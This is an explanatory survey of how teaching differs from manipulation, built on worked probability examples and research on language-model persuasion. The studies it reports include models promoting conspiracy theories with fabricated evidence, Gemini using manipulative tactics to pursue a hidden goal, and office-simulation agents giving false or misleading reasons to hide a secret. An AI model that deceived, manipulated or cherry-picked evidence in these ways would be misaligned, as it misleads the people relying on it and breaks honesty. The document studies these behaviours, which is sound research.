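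The salesman deceives the naive customer without lying. Showing both functions would have made her certain that the toy has two, while showing only A leaves her thinking the probability is 1/3, so p is 1/3. Whether he also damages her depends on what she does next. Suppose the toy costs $10 and is worth $16 to her if it has two functions and $8 if it has one. She should buy it if she thinks the probability of two functions is above 1/4. At 1/3, the naive customer still buys it and loses nothing. A trusting customer, who thinks the probability is 1/5, doesn't buy it and misses out on a toy worth $6 more to her than its price.

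Sobel compares each message with the other messages the sender could have sent, rather than with the receiver's prior belief. By this definition, the salesman also deceives a fully suspicious customer, although her score on the logarithmic test is zero. Partial disclosure is deceptive whenever the sender could have disclosed everything, even if it leaves the receiver better informed than before.

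The right measure of accuracy depends on the decision. The slides *On the Relation Between Damage and Deception* (Sobel, 2023) match each definition of deception to a class of decision makers whom that kind of deception would harm. The logarithmic score suits a gambler who divides her money among the possibilities in proportion to her beliefs, and a score of −0.41 means that she bets a third less on the truth. It would be the wrong score for a patient who must choose one treatment. Suppose she has the first of three illnesses, and her probabilities for them start at 40%, 30% and 30%. After a test, they are 45%, 55% and 0%. Her belief in the truth has risen, but she now treats the second illness because she thinks it is the most likely.

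To calculate damage, a researcher also has to assume how the receiver interprets messages. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) uses a naive listener who treats each stated fact as true with a fixed high probability, then takes the action with the highest expected reward. Victims have a harder time measuring the damage, because they don't know what they would have earned with full information. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) instead compares the reward a victim receives with the reward it expected. This wouldn't help the trusting customer, because she expected nothing from walking away and got nothing.

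A single message can be damaging even in a scheme that benefits the receiver overall. Suppose the engineer can credibly say only whether a bridge repair will cost more or less than $300,000. If the cost is $310,000, he will say "above", and the council will pay $650,000, which is $340,000 too much. If he had said "below", it would have paid $160,000 too little, so "above" is damaging. Yet listening to him reduces the council's average squared error by 63%. Sobel makes the same point about such games in general, and also proves that damage can't occur at an equilibrium when sender and receiver share a payoff. Defenders of the decision test can therefore apply it to the whole scheme rather than to each message, as Martínez does when judging accuracy.

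Sobel's definition of deception does not require damage, whereas the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires a material effect on consumers. Kellogg's once advertised that children who ate Frosted Mini-Wheats were 20% more attentive than children who skipped breakfast, and cited a study. The FTC argued that the claim was misleading without being literally false, because half of the children in the study had shown no improvement. In Sobel's terms, the damage is that parents bought too much of the cereal.

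### When a false rule helps

A receiver who always picks the best action for its beliefs can't do better with a false belief than with the truth, because accurate beliefs already lead to the best action. A false belief can serve a receiver better than the truth only if the receiver would act badly on the truth. Sobel allows for this when he mentions a sender who deceives someone to stop them from doing something self-destructive.

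A false rule might help the naive user of the modelling software. Suppose the software tells him that a variable adds nothing if it closely tracks one already in the model. This is false, since two such variables can each have a small effect of their own. But he will leave out the 14 extra variables, and will choose correctly on similar datasets for as long as he remembers the rule. In Çelikok and colleagues' simulations, this would count as education, because an explanation makes the user start avoiding collinear variables whether or not it is true.

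| What the software does | True target? | Truth more probable? | Same conclusion from all the data? | Right answer alone next time? | Better decision now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hides the extra variables | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Teaches the false rule | No | No | Yes, by his new method | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests everything and explains nothing | No target | No | Yes | No | No |

Defenders of the truth test would point out that the software could teach the true rule that one variable from each collinear group is usually enough. This rule is hardly longer than the false one and should lead to the same choices. If it does, there is no good reason to teach the false one. Defenders of the decision test can answer that a beginner may take "usually" as permission to add a few more variables, in which case the false rule works better.

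The decision test is also supposed to judge the result by the learner's own aims, which can be hard to identify. For example, someone might get a habitually late friend to the station on time by telling him that the 9:10 train leaves at 9:00. The lie helps him catch the train, as he wanted, but he may also want his friends to tell him the truth. Whether the lie was manipulative may depend on whether he would have agreed to it beforehand, and he could decide that only if he knew how his friend planned to get him there.

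## Telling teaching from manipulation by how the learner is moved

The latecomer caught his train because a friend lied about when it left, so if he objects, it must be to the method. Another group of tests for manipulation is therefore based on how the sender changes the learner's mind. The criteria are whether the influence would still work if the learner knew about it, whether it works through the learner's reasoning, and what the sender is trying to do.

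### If the learner knew the rule

One way to test a lesson is to imagine telling the learner how the sender picks evidence. If the sender wants her to believe hypothesis t and shows her evidence d, the openness gap is

gap = P(t | d, assumed rule) − P(t | d, actual rule)

The first term is her belief in t given the selection rule she assumes the sender follows. The second is the belief in t she would have, starting from the same prior, if she knew the rule the sender really follows. A positive gap means the sender's success depends partly on her being wrong about the rule.

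The toy salesman always shows function A alone, so a customer who knew his rule would keep her prior of 1/2 that the toy has one function. A naive customer's belief rises to 2/3, a gap of 0.17 from the informed customer's. A trusting customer's belief rises to 4/5 after one round of reasoning, a gap of 0.30, and further rounds bring the gap closer to 0.50. A fully suspicious customer stays at 1/2 because she has already guessed his rule.

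The gap is zero at the end of the recursion in Bayesian pedagogy, where the learner assumes exactly the rule the teacher follows. It is also zero for the prosecutor, whose rule is public. Openness doesn't guarantee that the receiver benefits, since half of the 60 defendants the judge convicts are innocent.

A helpful teacher can even have a negative gap. Suppose a toy has one function, A, and the teacher would leave B out of only a quarter of lessons on two-function toys. A naive learner, who doesn't realise that anyone is teaching her, sees A alone and gives a probability of 2/3 to the toy having one function. Learning the teacher's rule would strengthen her belief to 4/5.

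An inspector can't calculate the gap from one demonstration, but she could give the sender three two-function toys to demonstrate. The helpful teacher would leave function B out of all three lessons only one time in 64, while the salesman would always leave it out. This test still couldn't distinguish the salesman from a sender who had never discovered function B, because both have the same gap.

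Real people may not react to disclosure as Bayes' theorem requires. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, found that a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal shifted people's beliefs 78% less when the interface showed them the chatbot's tactics and incentives. The interface also warned people that the chatbot could be manipulative, so the warning may have contributed as much to the result as the information did. Simpler labels could have the opposite effect, since Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, cites growing evidence that telling users they are talking to an AI can deepen their trust in it.

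### Bypassing reasoning or exploiting it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of Irving, who has run out of reasons to give Tonya for doing what he wants. He might charm her, exaggerate the advantages, make her feel guilty, or put her in a mood that makes his option seem better than it is. Some philosophers say such tactics are manipulative because they bypass rational deliberation. A graphic picture of a smoker's lungs is a hard case for this view because it may bypass deliberation without obviously being manipulative.

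The philosopher Robert Noggle instead identifies manipulation by a fault in the resulting state of mind. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, summarise his 1996 account as saying that manipulation is a kind of trickery that can produce faulty desires and emotions as well as false beliefs. A fear of smoking is not faulty if it matches the danger. Critics objected that peer pressure and emotional blackmail need not trick anyone. In his 2025 book *Manipulation*, Noggle argues that all ordinary manipulation, including emotional blackmail, works by inducing mistakes. The philosopher Anne Barnhill adds that the faulty state is typically not in the person's best interests, which makes the definition depend partly on outcomes.

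El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, define two kinds of AI output, both likely to shape, reinforce or change people's beliefs, preferences or behaviour:

- Rationally persuasive output does this by providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence.
- Manipulative output does it by playing on biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, and is likely to weaken people's autonomy or the quality or integrity of their decision-making.

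In their view, manipulation harms people through the process itself, whatever the result, while rational persuasion can harm them only through its outcome. In their example, someone is persuaded to feed a child a nutritious meal and has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. The persuader resembles the demonstrator who never discovered B if he doesn't know about the allergy either, and the salesman if he does. In both cases he provides relevant facts, and the definition of rational persuasion doesn't cover what he leaves out.

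The salesman's demonstration arguably fits both definitions. Function A is a relevant fact, but El-Sayed and colleagues also list cherry-picking among the ways an AI system can alter the setting in which people choose, a category they rate as an intermediate risk. Their requirement that rational persuasion suit its audience may help decide between the two. Under that requirement, they say, sound arguments in a language the listener doesn't speak would be manipulation in disguise. By the same logic, a true fact is not rational persuasion if the sender expects the listener to misread it.

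The customer applies Bayes' theorem correctly, but to a false premise about the salesman's rule. Lessons in probability wouldn't protect her. She needs information about the salesman, whereas Tonya might resist a guilt trip by thinking it over. Misleading by selection therefore exploits sound reasoning instead of bypassing it. A definition of manipulation that covered only biases and mental shortcuts would exclude it. Noggle's definition includes it because the customer ends up with a mistaken belief, however well she reasoned.

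Noggle's test and the openness test give the same result for a learner who has the right prior and updates correctly, because true evidence can mislead her systematically only if she is wrong about the rule. Under both tests, the prosecutor does not manipulate the judge, because the judge's beliefs are correct. The tests give different results for Irving if Tonya knows exactly how he is trying to make her feel guilty and gives in anyway.

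*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a newer paper from Google DeepMind, defines rational persuasion as relying on transparent goals and succeeding only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny. The salesman meets neither condition. Yet the control group in the paper's experiments read information cards chosen to favour one side, so the baseline included one-sided selection.

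### What the sender hides and what it intends

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe manipulation by AI systems along four axes:

- An incentive exists for a behaviour if the behaviour increases the system's reward, or reduces its loss, during training.
- A system has intent if its behaviour makes sense as the product of reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective.
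- Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
- Harm, in one of the definitions they review, means that the person would have been better off overall if the system had not acted.

No single criterion is enough to tell teaching from manipulation. A program that chooses the order of maths exercises has an incentive to change pupils' beliefs, and it must act on that incentive to be useful. Some researchers have proposed treating all intentional influence as manipulation, which would count both this program and a salesman as manipulative. Whether influence is harmful depends on what would have happened without it, and Carroll and colleagues point out that choosing this comparison involves value judgements. It is hard to say, for instance, what someone's political views would have been without a recommendation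 system.

Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. In their view, a person who knows about the influence and agrees to it has been persuaded, and one who knows but doesn't agree has been coerced. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) gives guilt trips as a counterexample, since they can work openly. Klenk (2021) subtitles *(Online) manipulation* "sometimes hidden, always careless". Covertness is not sufficient for manipulation either, because the naive learner with a helpful teacher doesn't know that anyone is influencing her, but she would have no reason to change her mind if she found out.

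Two people who say the same thing can differ in intent. Someone who wants to stop you boarding a plane might tell you about real, recent crashes, while a friend might mention the same crashes over dinner with no such plan. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, offer a test for intent. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent, provided that the other action was guaranteed to produce the same outcome. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if he could get the money without a fire. But he would still burn it down if the car were guaranteed to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

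Suppose the salesman leaves B out only because he wants the customer to think there is one function. If she were certain to think so anyway, he would be just as happy to show both, so he intends her false belief. A demonstrator who never discovered B doesn't intend it. A harder case is a salesman who leaves B out to save the batteries, knowing that it will mislead her. He would still leave B out if she were certain to hold the false belief anyway, so her belief is only a side effect. Ward and colleagues deliberately exclude such side effects from what an agent intends, though some legal definitions of intent include them if they are almost certain. Klenk's word "careless" seems to fit this salesman better.

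Intent can also fail to distinguish a helpful system from a harmful one. In another example from the same paper, a recommendation system earns a point whenever a user watches something. The user watches anything that matches his taste in comedy or drama, and anything addictive. Matching his taste and showing addictive content both earn the maximum, and under either policy the system intends him to watch. The policies differ only in how they get him to watch. If addictive content didn't tempt him, only the policy of matching his taste would still work.

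Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use an earlier definition by Ward and others for games represented as causal graphs. A sender deceives a receiver about a claim if three conditions hold:

1. The sender intentionally causes the receiver's decision.
2. The receiver believes the claim, and it is false.
3. The sender does not believe the claim.

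An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the claim was false. Researchers can apply this definition without looking inside the agent, but it conflicts with openness.

In the paper's war game, an army is strong 90% of the time and can defend or retreat. Its opponent sees this choice and wants to attack only a weak army. The army earns two points if the opponent doesn't attack, plus one for defending when strong or retreating when weak. At equilibrium the army always defends, and the opponent attacks only if the army retreats. A weak army therefore earns two points by defending but would earn only one by retreating. It would retreat and earn three if it were sure of avoiding an attack, so when it defends, it intends to prevent the attack.

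By the causal definition, the weak army deceives its opponent, which acts as though the army were strong. But the opponent knows the army's rule, and after seeing the army defend, it still gives "strong" its prior probability of 90%, so the openness gap is zero. The prosecutor's rule is also public, but by the causal definition he deceives the judge about each of the 30 innocent people she convicts, because she acts as though she had observed their guilt.

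Sahbane and colleagues also tried to train senders that don't deceive. One method removed the sender's influence on the receiver during training. That worked in the war game but failed in a second game, where the sender usually gained by helping the receiver guess a number. Without influence, the sender couldn't learn to inform the receiver. With a method that rejected only deceptive policies, the sender reported honestly. The games are simple enough to solve by hand, but they illustrate why a ban on all influence would also rule out teaching.

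Kenton and colleagues define manipulation without intent. In their definition, a language system's communication is manipulative if a person takes it in and responds in a way that benefits the system, for at least one of these reasons:

- The communication bypassed her rational deliberation.
- She adopted a faulty mental state.
- She was under pressure because the system would impose a cost on her for refusing.

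They replace intent with benefit because developers often know what objective they trained a system on and can check whether the person's response serves it. This check separates systematic manipulation from random error. Carroll and colleagues see a risk in leaving out intent, because a system trying things at random might stumble on a rewarded but harmful behaviour, which looks more like an accident than manipulation.

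Kenton and colleagues admit that their definition may be too broad. It could include a joke that works by briefly creating a false belief, or a story that plays on the reader's emotions. It would also include a tutoring program that was rewarded for its pupils' test results and taught them a useful but slightly false rule. They accept some excess breadth because they would rather know about all such behaviour, even when it benefits people. That is a good reason to use the definition for monitoring, but a weaker reason to use it for assigning blame.

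### Five cases

The table applies the outcome tests and the process tests to five cases. In the helpful lesson, a teacher honestly demonstrates a one-function toy to a trusting learner. The toy omission is the salesman's demonstration to a trusting customer. In the hidden variables case, the modelling software withholds the 14 collinear variables from a user who assumes its list is complete. In the useful simplification, the software gives the false rule that a variable adds nothing if it closely tracks one already in the model.

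| Test | Helpful lesson | Toy omission | Hidden variables | Prosecutor | Useful simplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True target | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Truth more probable | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass, on average | Fail |
| Same conclusion from all the data | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass, by the new method |
| Right answer alone next time | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
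| Better decision | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| No positive openness gap | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| No mistake induced | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Not covert | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| No false belief intended | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail, by the causal definition | Fail |

The software passes the last test because its plan doesn't depend on the user's false belief that the list is complete. The plan would work just as well if he knew about the other variables but couldn't add them.

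Most people would probably call the helpful lesson and the useful simplification teaching, and the toy omission manipulation. No pair of process tests gives that result, because the simplification fails all four. A process test and an outcome test can do it together, if a lesson counts as manipulative only when it fails both. The best pair depends on what you think of the software and the prosecutor:

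- An intended false belief without a better decision picks out the salesman and the prosecutor. It also excuses the demonstrator who never discovered B.
- A positive openness gap without a better decision picks out only the salesman. This suits people who think that a prosecutor can't manipulate a judge who knows his rule, but it condemns the ignorant demonstrator too.
- A positive openness gap without the ability to get the right answer alone picks out the salesman and the software. This suits people who object to keeping the user dependent, but it also condemns the ignorant demonstrator.

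The EU's AI Act similarly combines process and outcome. According to Akbulut and colleagues, it bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

No pair of tests works for every case. Suppose the latecomer's friend tells him, knowing it is false, that trains always leave ten minutes before the time on the timetable. The latecomer now catches every train, and can do so alone with any timetable. The lie passes and fails the same tests as the useful simplification, yet many people would call it manipulation. You might be able to tell the two apart by asking whether the learner would still follow the rule, rather than still believe it, after hearing why the sender gave it. The software's user might well keep following a rough rule that saves beginners from a common mistake, while the latecomer would probably go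 back to trusting the timetable.

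## What language models do when they teach and when they mislead

A language model usually gets its aim from training or instructions, so researchers can give the same model a helpful or harmful aim and compare the results. Most such experiments measure how far the model moves its audience towards the assigned conclusion. Fewer test whether the audience ends up closer to the truth, or whether people would still be convinced if they knew the model's aim.

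### Training a model to explain

Most of the models in the graph-teaching task chose good lessons without special training. Cetin and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, trained a model specifically to teach. It receives a problem together with the correct solution, and writes an explanation that connects the two for a student model. In simplified form, its reward is

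ln P(solution | problem, explanation) − λD

P is the probability the student assigns to the correct solution after reading the explanation. D measures how unnatural the explanation would seem to a student that had seen only the problem, and λ sets the weight of D.

Without D, the teacher could score well by just stating the answer. Suppose "the answer is 42" raises the student's probability for the right answer to 99% but has a D of 3, while a worked explanation raises it to 60% and has a D of 0.5. With λ = 1, stating the answer scores −3.01 and the worked explanation scores −1.01, so training favours the explanation.

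The teacher had only seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but students trained on its explanations did better on competition maths and graduate-level questions than students trained on edited reasoning from far larger models. Its explanations also worked for students larger than the teacher.

The first term of the reward differs from the logarithmic test of whether the truth becomes more probable only by the student's prior, which no explanation can change. The exam results measure whether the student gets the right answer without help next time. Neither shows that people would learn from these explanations, because D depends on what seems natural to a particular model.

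The same reward would work with a wrong solution in place of the right one. Saha, Hase and Bansal had already found in *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?* (2023) that a teacher model could help or mislead a weaker one. Its explanations improved the weaker model's answers, including later answers to questions it had not explained. When the teacher was told to mislead the weaker model, that model did no better than chance.

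### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Experiments with people also began with helpful aims and later tested harmful ones. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reported that a conversation with a language model reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%, and that the effect lasted at least two months. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether a model could increase such beliefs as well as reduce them.

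Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 to 100. A model then argued either for or against the theory. The model's instructions allowed it to invent evidence in every row of the table except the third. The last column gives the share of the model's supporting claims that an automated fact-checker rated false.

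| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

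The fact-checker rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so these experiments measure both whether the target is true and whether the truth becomes more probable. If you treat the ratings as probabilities, the logarithmic score of someone who started at 55 and moved by the average amount in the first row would rise by 0.24 after hearing the case against a false theory and fall by 0.36 after hearing the case for it. Large shifts were more common toward the truth, which the averages don't show. With that model, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when it argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

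The instruction to be accurate cut the effect of arguing for a theory by almost two thirds, but had little effect on arguing against one. In about 15% of conversations, the model did not argue for the theory despite being told to, and belief fell by 14.4 points. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was only 64% of the standard model's. By a rough calculation, weaker arguments account for slightly more than half of the total reduction, and failures to argue for the theory account for the rest.

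The model could still mislead people with mostly accurate claims. When the standard model argued for a theory, belief rose by 11.5 points in the most accurate quarter of conversations, about as much as in the others. With the accuracy instruction, belief rose by 5.1 points in the most accurate quarter. Costello and colleagues suggest the model emphasised suggestive facts and left out context, as the toy salesman did.

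When instructed to promote a theory, GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5% of conversations and refused in another 15.6%, and people's belief in the theory fell by an average of 14 points. A developer can therefore build a model that resists such instructions, though the other three models in that experiment mostly complied.

After a model had argued for a theory, the researchers told people that it might have used false information, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second, one person's belief that the government used chemtrails to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 after the first conversation, then fell to 10 after the correction. This resembles the openness test, but people learned about the deception and heard counter-evidence in the same session, so the results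 don't show how much each one lowered belief. Because the researchers corrected the false claims promptly, as an ethical safeguard, nobody knows how long the false beliefs would have lasted.

People were more cautious about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to share it. When the models argued against the theory, the share of people willing to post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points. When Claude or Grok argued for it, that share rose by less than nine points, and neither increase was statistically significant.

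### More claims, less accuracy

Conspiracy theories suit these tests because most are false. Political questions often have no correct answer, but researchers can still check the claims a model makes to support a position. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue for positions on 707 issues in conversations with 76,977 people in the UK, and checked 466,769 of the models' claims.

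Models were most persuasive when instructed to provide facts and evidence. This instruction moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to persuade. It also made some models less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with this instruction, compared with 78% with other instructions.

The researchers also trained a second model to predict which reply would change someone's opinion most, and used it to choose among at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This is close to the teacher's rule in Bayesian pedagogy with a very high α, except that the target was an assigned opinion. For the open models they tested, choosing replies this way added 2.3 points of persuasion and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

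False claims were probably a by-product of the persuasion rather than its cause. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The number of claims seems to have mattered more. On average, the models made 5.6 claims per conversation, of which 16% were inaccurate. In the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training, they made 22.1 claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. Someone talking to the most persuasive models would therefore hear about 16 accurate claims instead of five, and six or seven inaccurate ones instead of one.

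Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared language models with competitive debaters and professional canvassers. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and they chose the issues and were paid to prepare. The models still moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than the canvassers did. In a separate test, people who talked to a model gave 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than people who talked to a canvasser.

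Speed seems to explain much of this advantage. The models wrote an average of 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and reply length, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI.

People could hardly tell when a persuader was inaccurate. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated only 0.05 with how strongly people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

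Both studies measure how well the sender achieves its aim and whether its claims are accurate, but not whether people's beliefs became more accurate overall or whether people made better decisions. The participants were also paid for these conversations, and might not otherwise have stayed for a dozen claims about housing policy.

### Warning people first

A warning gives a learner part of the sender's selection rule, so it is a partial version of the openness test. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants that language models can have instructions to persuade and may present information selectively, before a model tried to change their political views. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warnings reduced the change in attitudes by 48%.

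The true percentage may be higher than 48%. People who give an extreme answer the first time often give a milder one the second time, whatever they have heard in between. Because the models usually argued against a person's initial view, this shift would have looked like persuasion. If it was equally large with and without the warning, the warning removed more than 48% of the actual persuasion.

In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the model would take. Orchinik and Rand found no significant difference between the effects of this warning and the general one, although in theory someone who knows the direction of a bias knows which way to correct for it. People may have become warier of the whole conversation instead of working out what the model had left out. If so, the warning might also weaken an honest teacher's influence, which the experiments did not test. The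 warning did not significantly reduce trust in AI in general.

### Counting manipulative tactics

Akbulut and colleagues measured Gemini 3 Pro's tactics and their effects separately, in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. One group talked to a version of the model told to use specific manipulative tactics to pursue a hidden goal. A second group talked to a version with the same kind of hidden goal that was also told not to deceive or invent information. The control group read one-sided information cards.

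| Domain | What people decided | Where the model beat the cards |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Whether to support a policy | Beliefs and willingness to sign a petition, but not donations |
| Finance | How to divide money between a steady fund and a risky one | Beliefs and willingness to invest a bonus, but not interest in seeing an adviser |
| Health | Which of two food supplements they preferred | Getting people to switch sides, but only with explicit instructions to manipulate |

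In the health experiments, people who already leaned towards the model's choice or had no preference were less likely to move further towards it after talking to the second version than after reading the cards. The health cards looked like reviews from focus groups, which may have been unusually convincing. People also thought the model was less knowledgeable and more repetitive in these experiments than in the others.

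The researchers counted manipulative tactics only in public policy, because they had validated their automated judge only there. They looked for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises, false urgency and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies when the instructions called for manipulation, and in 8.8% when they did not.

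Using more manipulative tactics did not reliably produce more influence. In public policy, the first version used them more than three times as often as the second, but the two did not differ significantly on any measured outcome. Explicit instructions did increase influence in some other cases, such as strengthening people's existing preference for a fund. Blaming or disparaging other groups and making people doubt their surroundings were both correlated with more belief change, while appeals to fear or guilt were correlated with less. These correlations don't show that the tactics caused the differences, since the model might, for example, have appealed to guilt more often when someone was already resisting. Akbulut and colleagues also did not correct for the number of comparisons.

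Results also varied between countries. Of 24 comparisons between India and either the UK or the US, 22 showed a significant difference. In health and public policy, Indian participants strengthened their beliefs less often, but were more likely to commit to an action or spend part of their bonus.

The comparison with cards may exaggerate the effect of manipulation, because the groups also differed in whether they had a conversation or read. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. The difference between the two versions of Gemini is better evidence about the effect of tactics, since both groups had a conversation.

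The count of tactics measures how often the model used tactics meant to bypass people's reasoning. Both versions also had a hidden goal, so both fail the covertness test by design. The experiments did not measure whether people made better or worse decisions. The funds and supplements were fictitious, and each pair traded risk against benefit, so neither option was correct.

### Agents with a secret to keep

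Akbulut and colleagues gave their model a hidden goal, but an agent acting for someone can also learn a secret while doing its work. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulates an office where agents assign their employees to projects. Alice and Carol have each told friends in confidence that they want to avoid Bob because of harassment and sexist comments. One of them has to work with him, and another agent keeps asking for reasons.

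Alice's agent can reveal her secret, refuse to explain, give in, or offer a different reason. That reason may be false, or true but unrelated to the decision. In one version of the simulation, her agent can accept a colleague's meeting request and so have a true excuse for missing Bob's first meeting. Taraz and colleagues call it misdirection when an agent substitutes a true reason for the real one. An agent that does this leaves out a fact about its motive, much as the salesman leaves out a fact about the toy.

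Nobody instructed the agents to deceive, but of the 140 that ran on open-weight models (models anyone can download), 135 tried to avoid Bob, and 107 of those gave a false or misleading reason. The 107 include both false claims and misdirection, so it is unclear how many of these agents stated only true facts. In their reasoning, agents also often acknowledged evidence against a claim and then concluded that the claim was not false.

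With no confidentiality instruction, 71% of agents revealed the secret. The share fell to 29% with a moderate instruction and 1% with a strong one. Most runs ended without a valid assignment because neither Alice's agent nor Carol's gave in.

An automated judge decided whether each agent had systematically tried to cause a false belief. This is similar to testing whether the sender intends a false belief, but Taraz and colleagues deliberately left intent out of their definition because a model's written reasoning may not reflect why it acts. Giving Alice's colleagues a substitute reason would also be deceptive by Sobel's definition, since telling the truth would have left them with more accurate beliefs. But telling the truth would also have exposed something Alice had asked her friends to keep private. Refusing to explain would have been honest and discreet but would probably have prolonged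 the deadlock.

The researchers built the office to make that choice hard. They instructed agents not to hand the decision to someone else and removed the only other person who could have taken the job. Agents also often said they might be in a test. The 107 cases are therefore evidence of what these models can do under pressure, but a poor guide to how often they would do it in a real office.

### Models as learners

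A model also has to decide when to believe a user. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) measures how often a model gives in when a user disputes its answer. When users appealed to authority, GPT-6 Luna Pro conceded to 55.5% of those who were right and 5.3% of those who were wrong. When users simply persisted, it conceded to 82.8% of those who were right and 21.3% of those who were wrong.

Persistence made the model more willing to concede than authority did, but no better at telling good corrections from bad ones. Signal detection theory separates the two by converting the rates at which the model concedes to good and bad corrections into positions on a bell curve. The distance between the positions measures how well the model tells the corrections apart, and it was 1.72 for both authority and persistence. If half of the users who dispute an answer are right, 91% of the model's concessions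 to authority would be correct, compared with 80% of its concessions to persistence. These figures measure whether the model moves towards the truth, but not whether it understands why the user is pushing.

*Beyond Skepticism* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) asked models to take a teacher's motives into account. A simulated student translated a difficult sentence, then either received deliberate feedback from a teacher or accidentally saw the teacher's own translation. The student and teacher were either cooperating or competing. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, deliberate feedback shifted the student's confidence by 0.42 if the teacher was cooperating and 0.31 if the teacher was competing. Accidentally seeing the teacher's translation shifted it by 0.65 and 0.58, respectively.

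Discounting a competitor's advice makes sense. But Chen and colleagues also count it as good judgement when a model trusts deliberate feedback less than an accidental glimpse, even if the teacher is cooperative. If the two translations were equally informative, a trusting learner would trust the deliberate feedback more. By that standard, GPT-4o was too suspicious of cooperative teachers.

Chen and colleagues also propose prompting a model to reason about the teacher's aims and incentives, and report that this improves these judgements. Their figures need checking, because a second table gives GPT-4o's average shift after deliberate feedback as 0.52, although the two figures above average 0.37. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's figure has a similar discrepancy. Both errors make the new prompt look better by comparison.

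The paper's most useful comparison uses real language lessons, feedback videos and forum posts. It compares each model's trust in the instruction with the predictions of a Bayesian learner that takes motives into account. GPT-4o's correlation with that learner was between −0.01 and 0.12. With a prompt to consider the speaker's motives, it rose to between 0.14 and 0.31, so even then GPT-4o's trust only loosely followed what those motives would justify.
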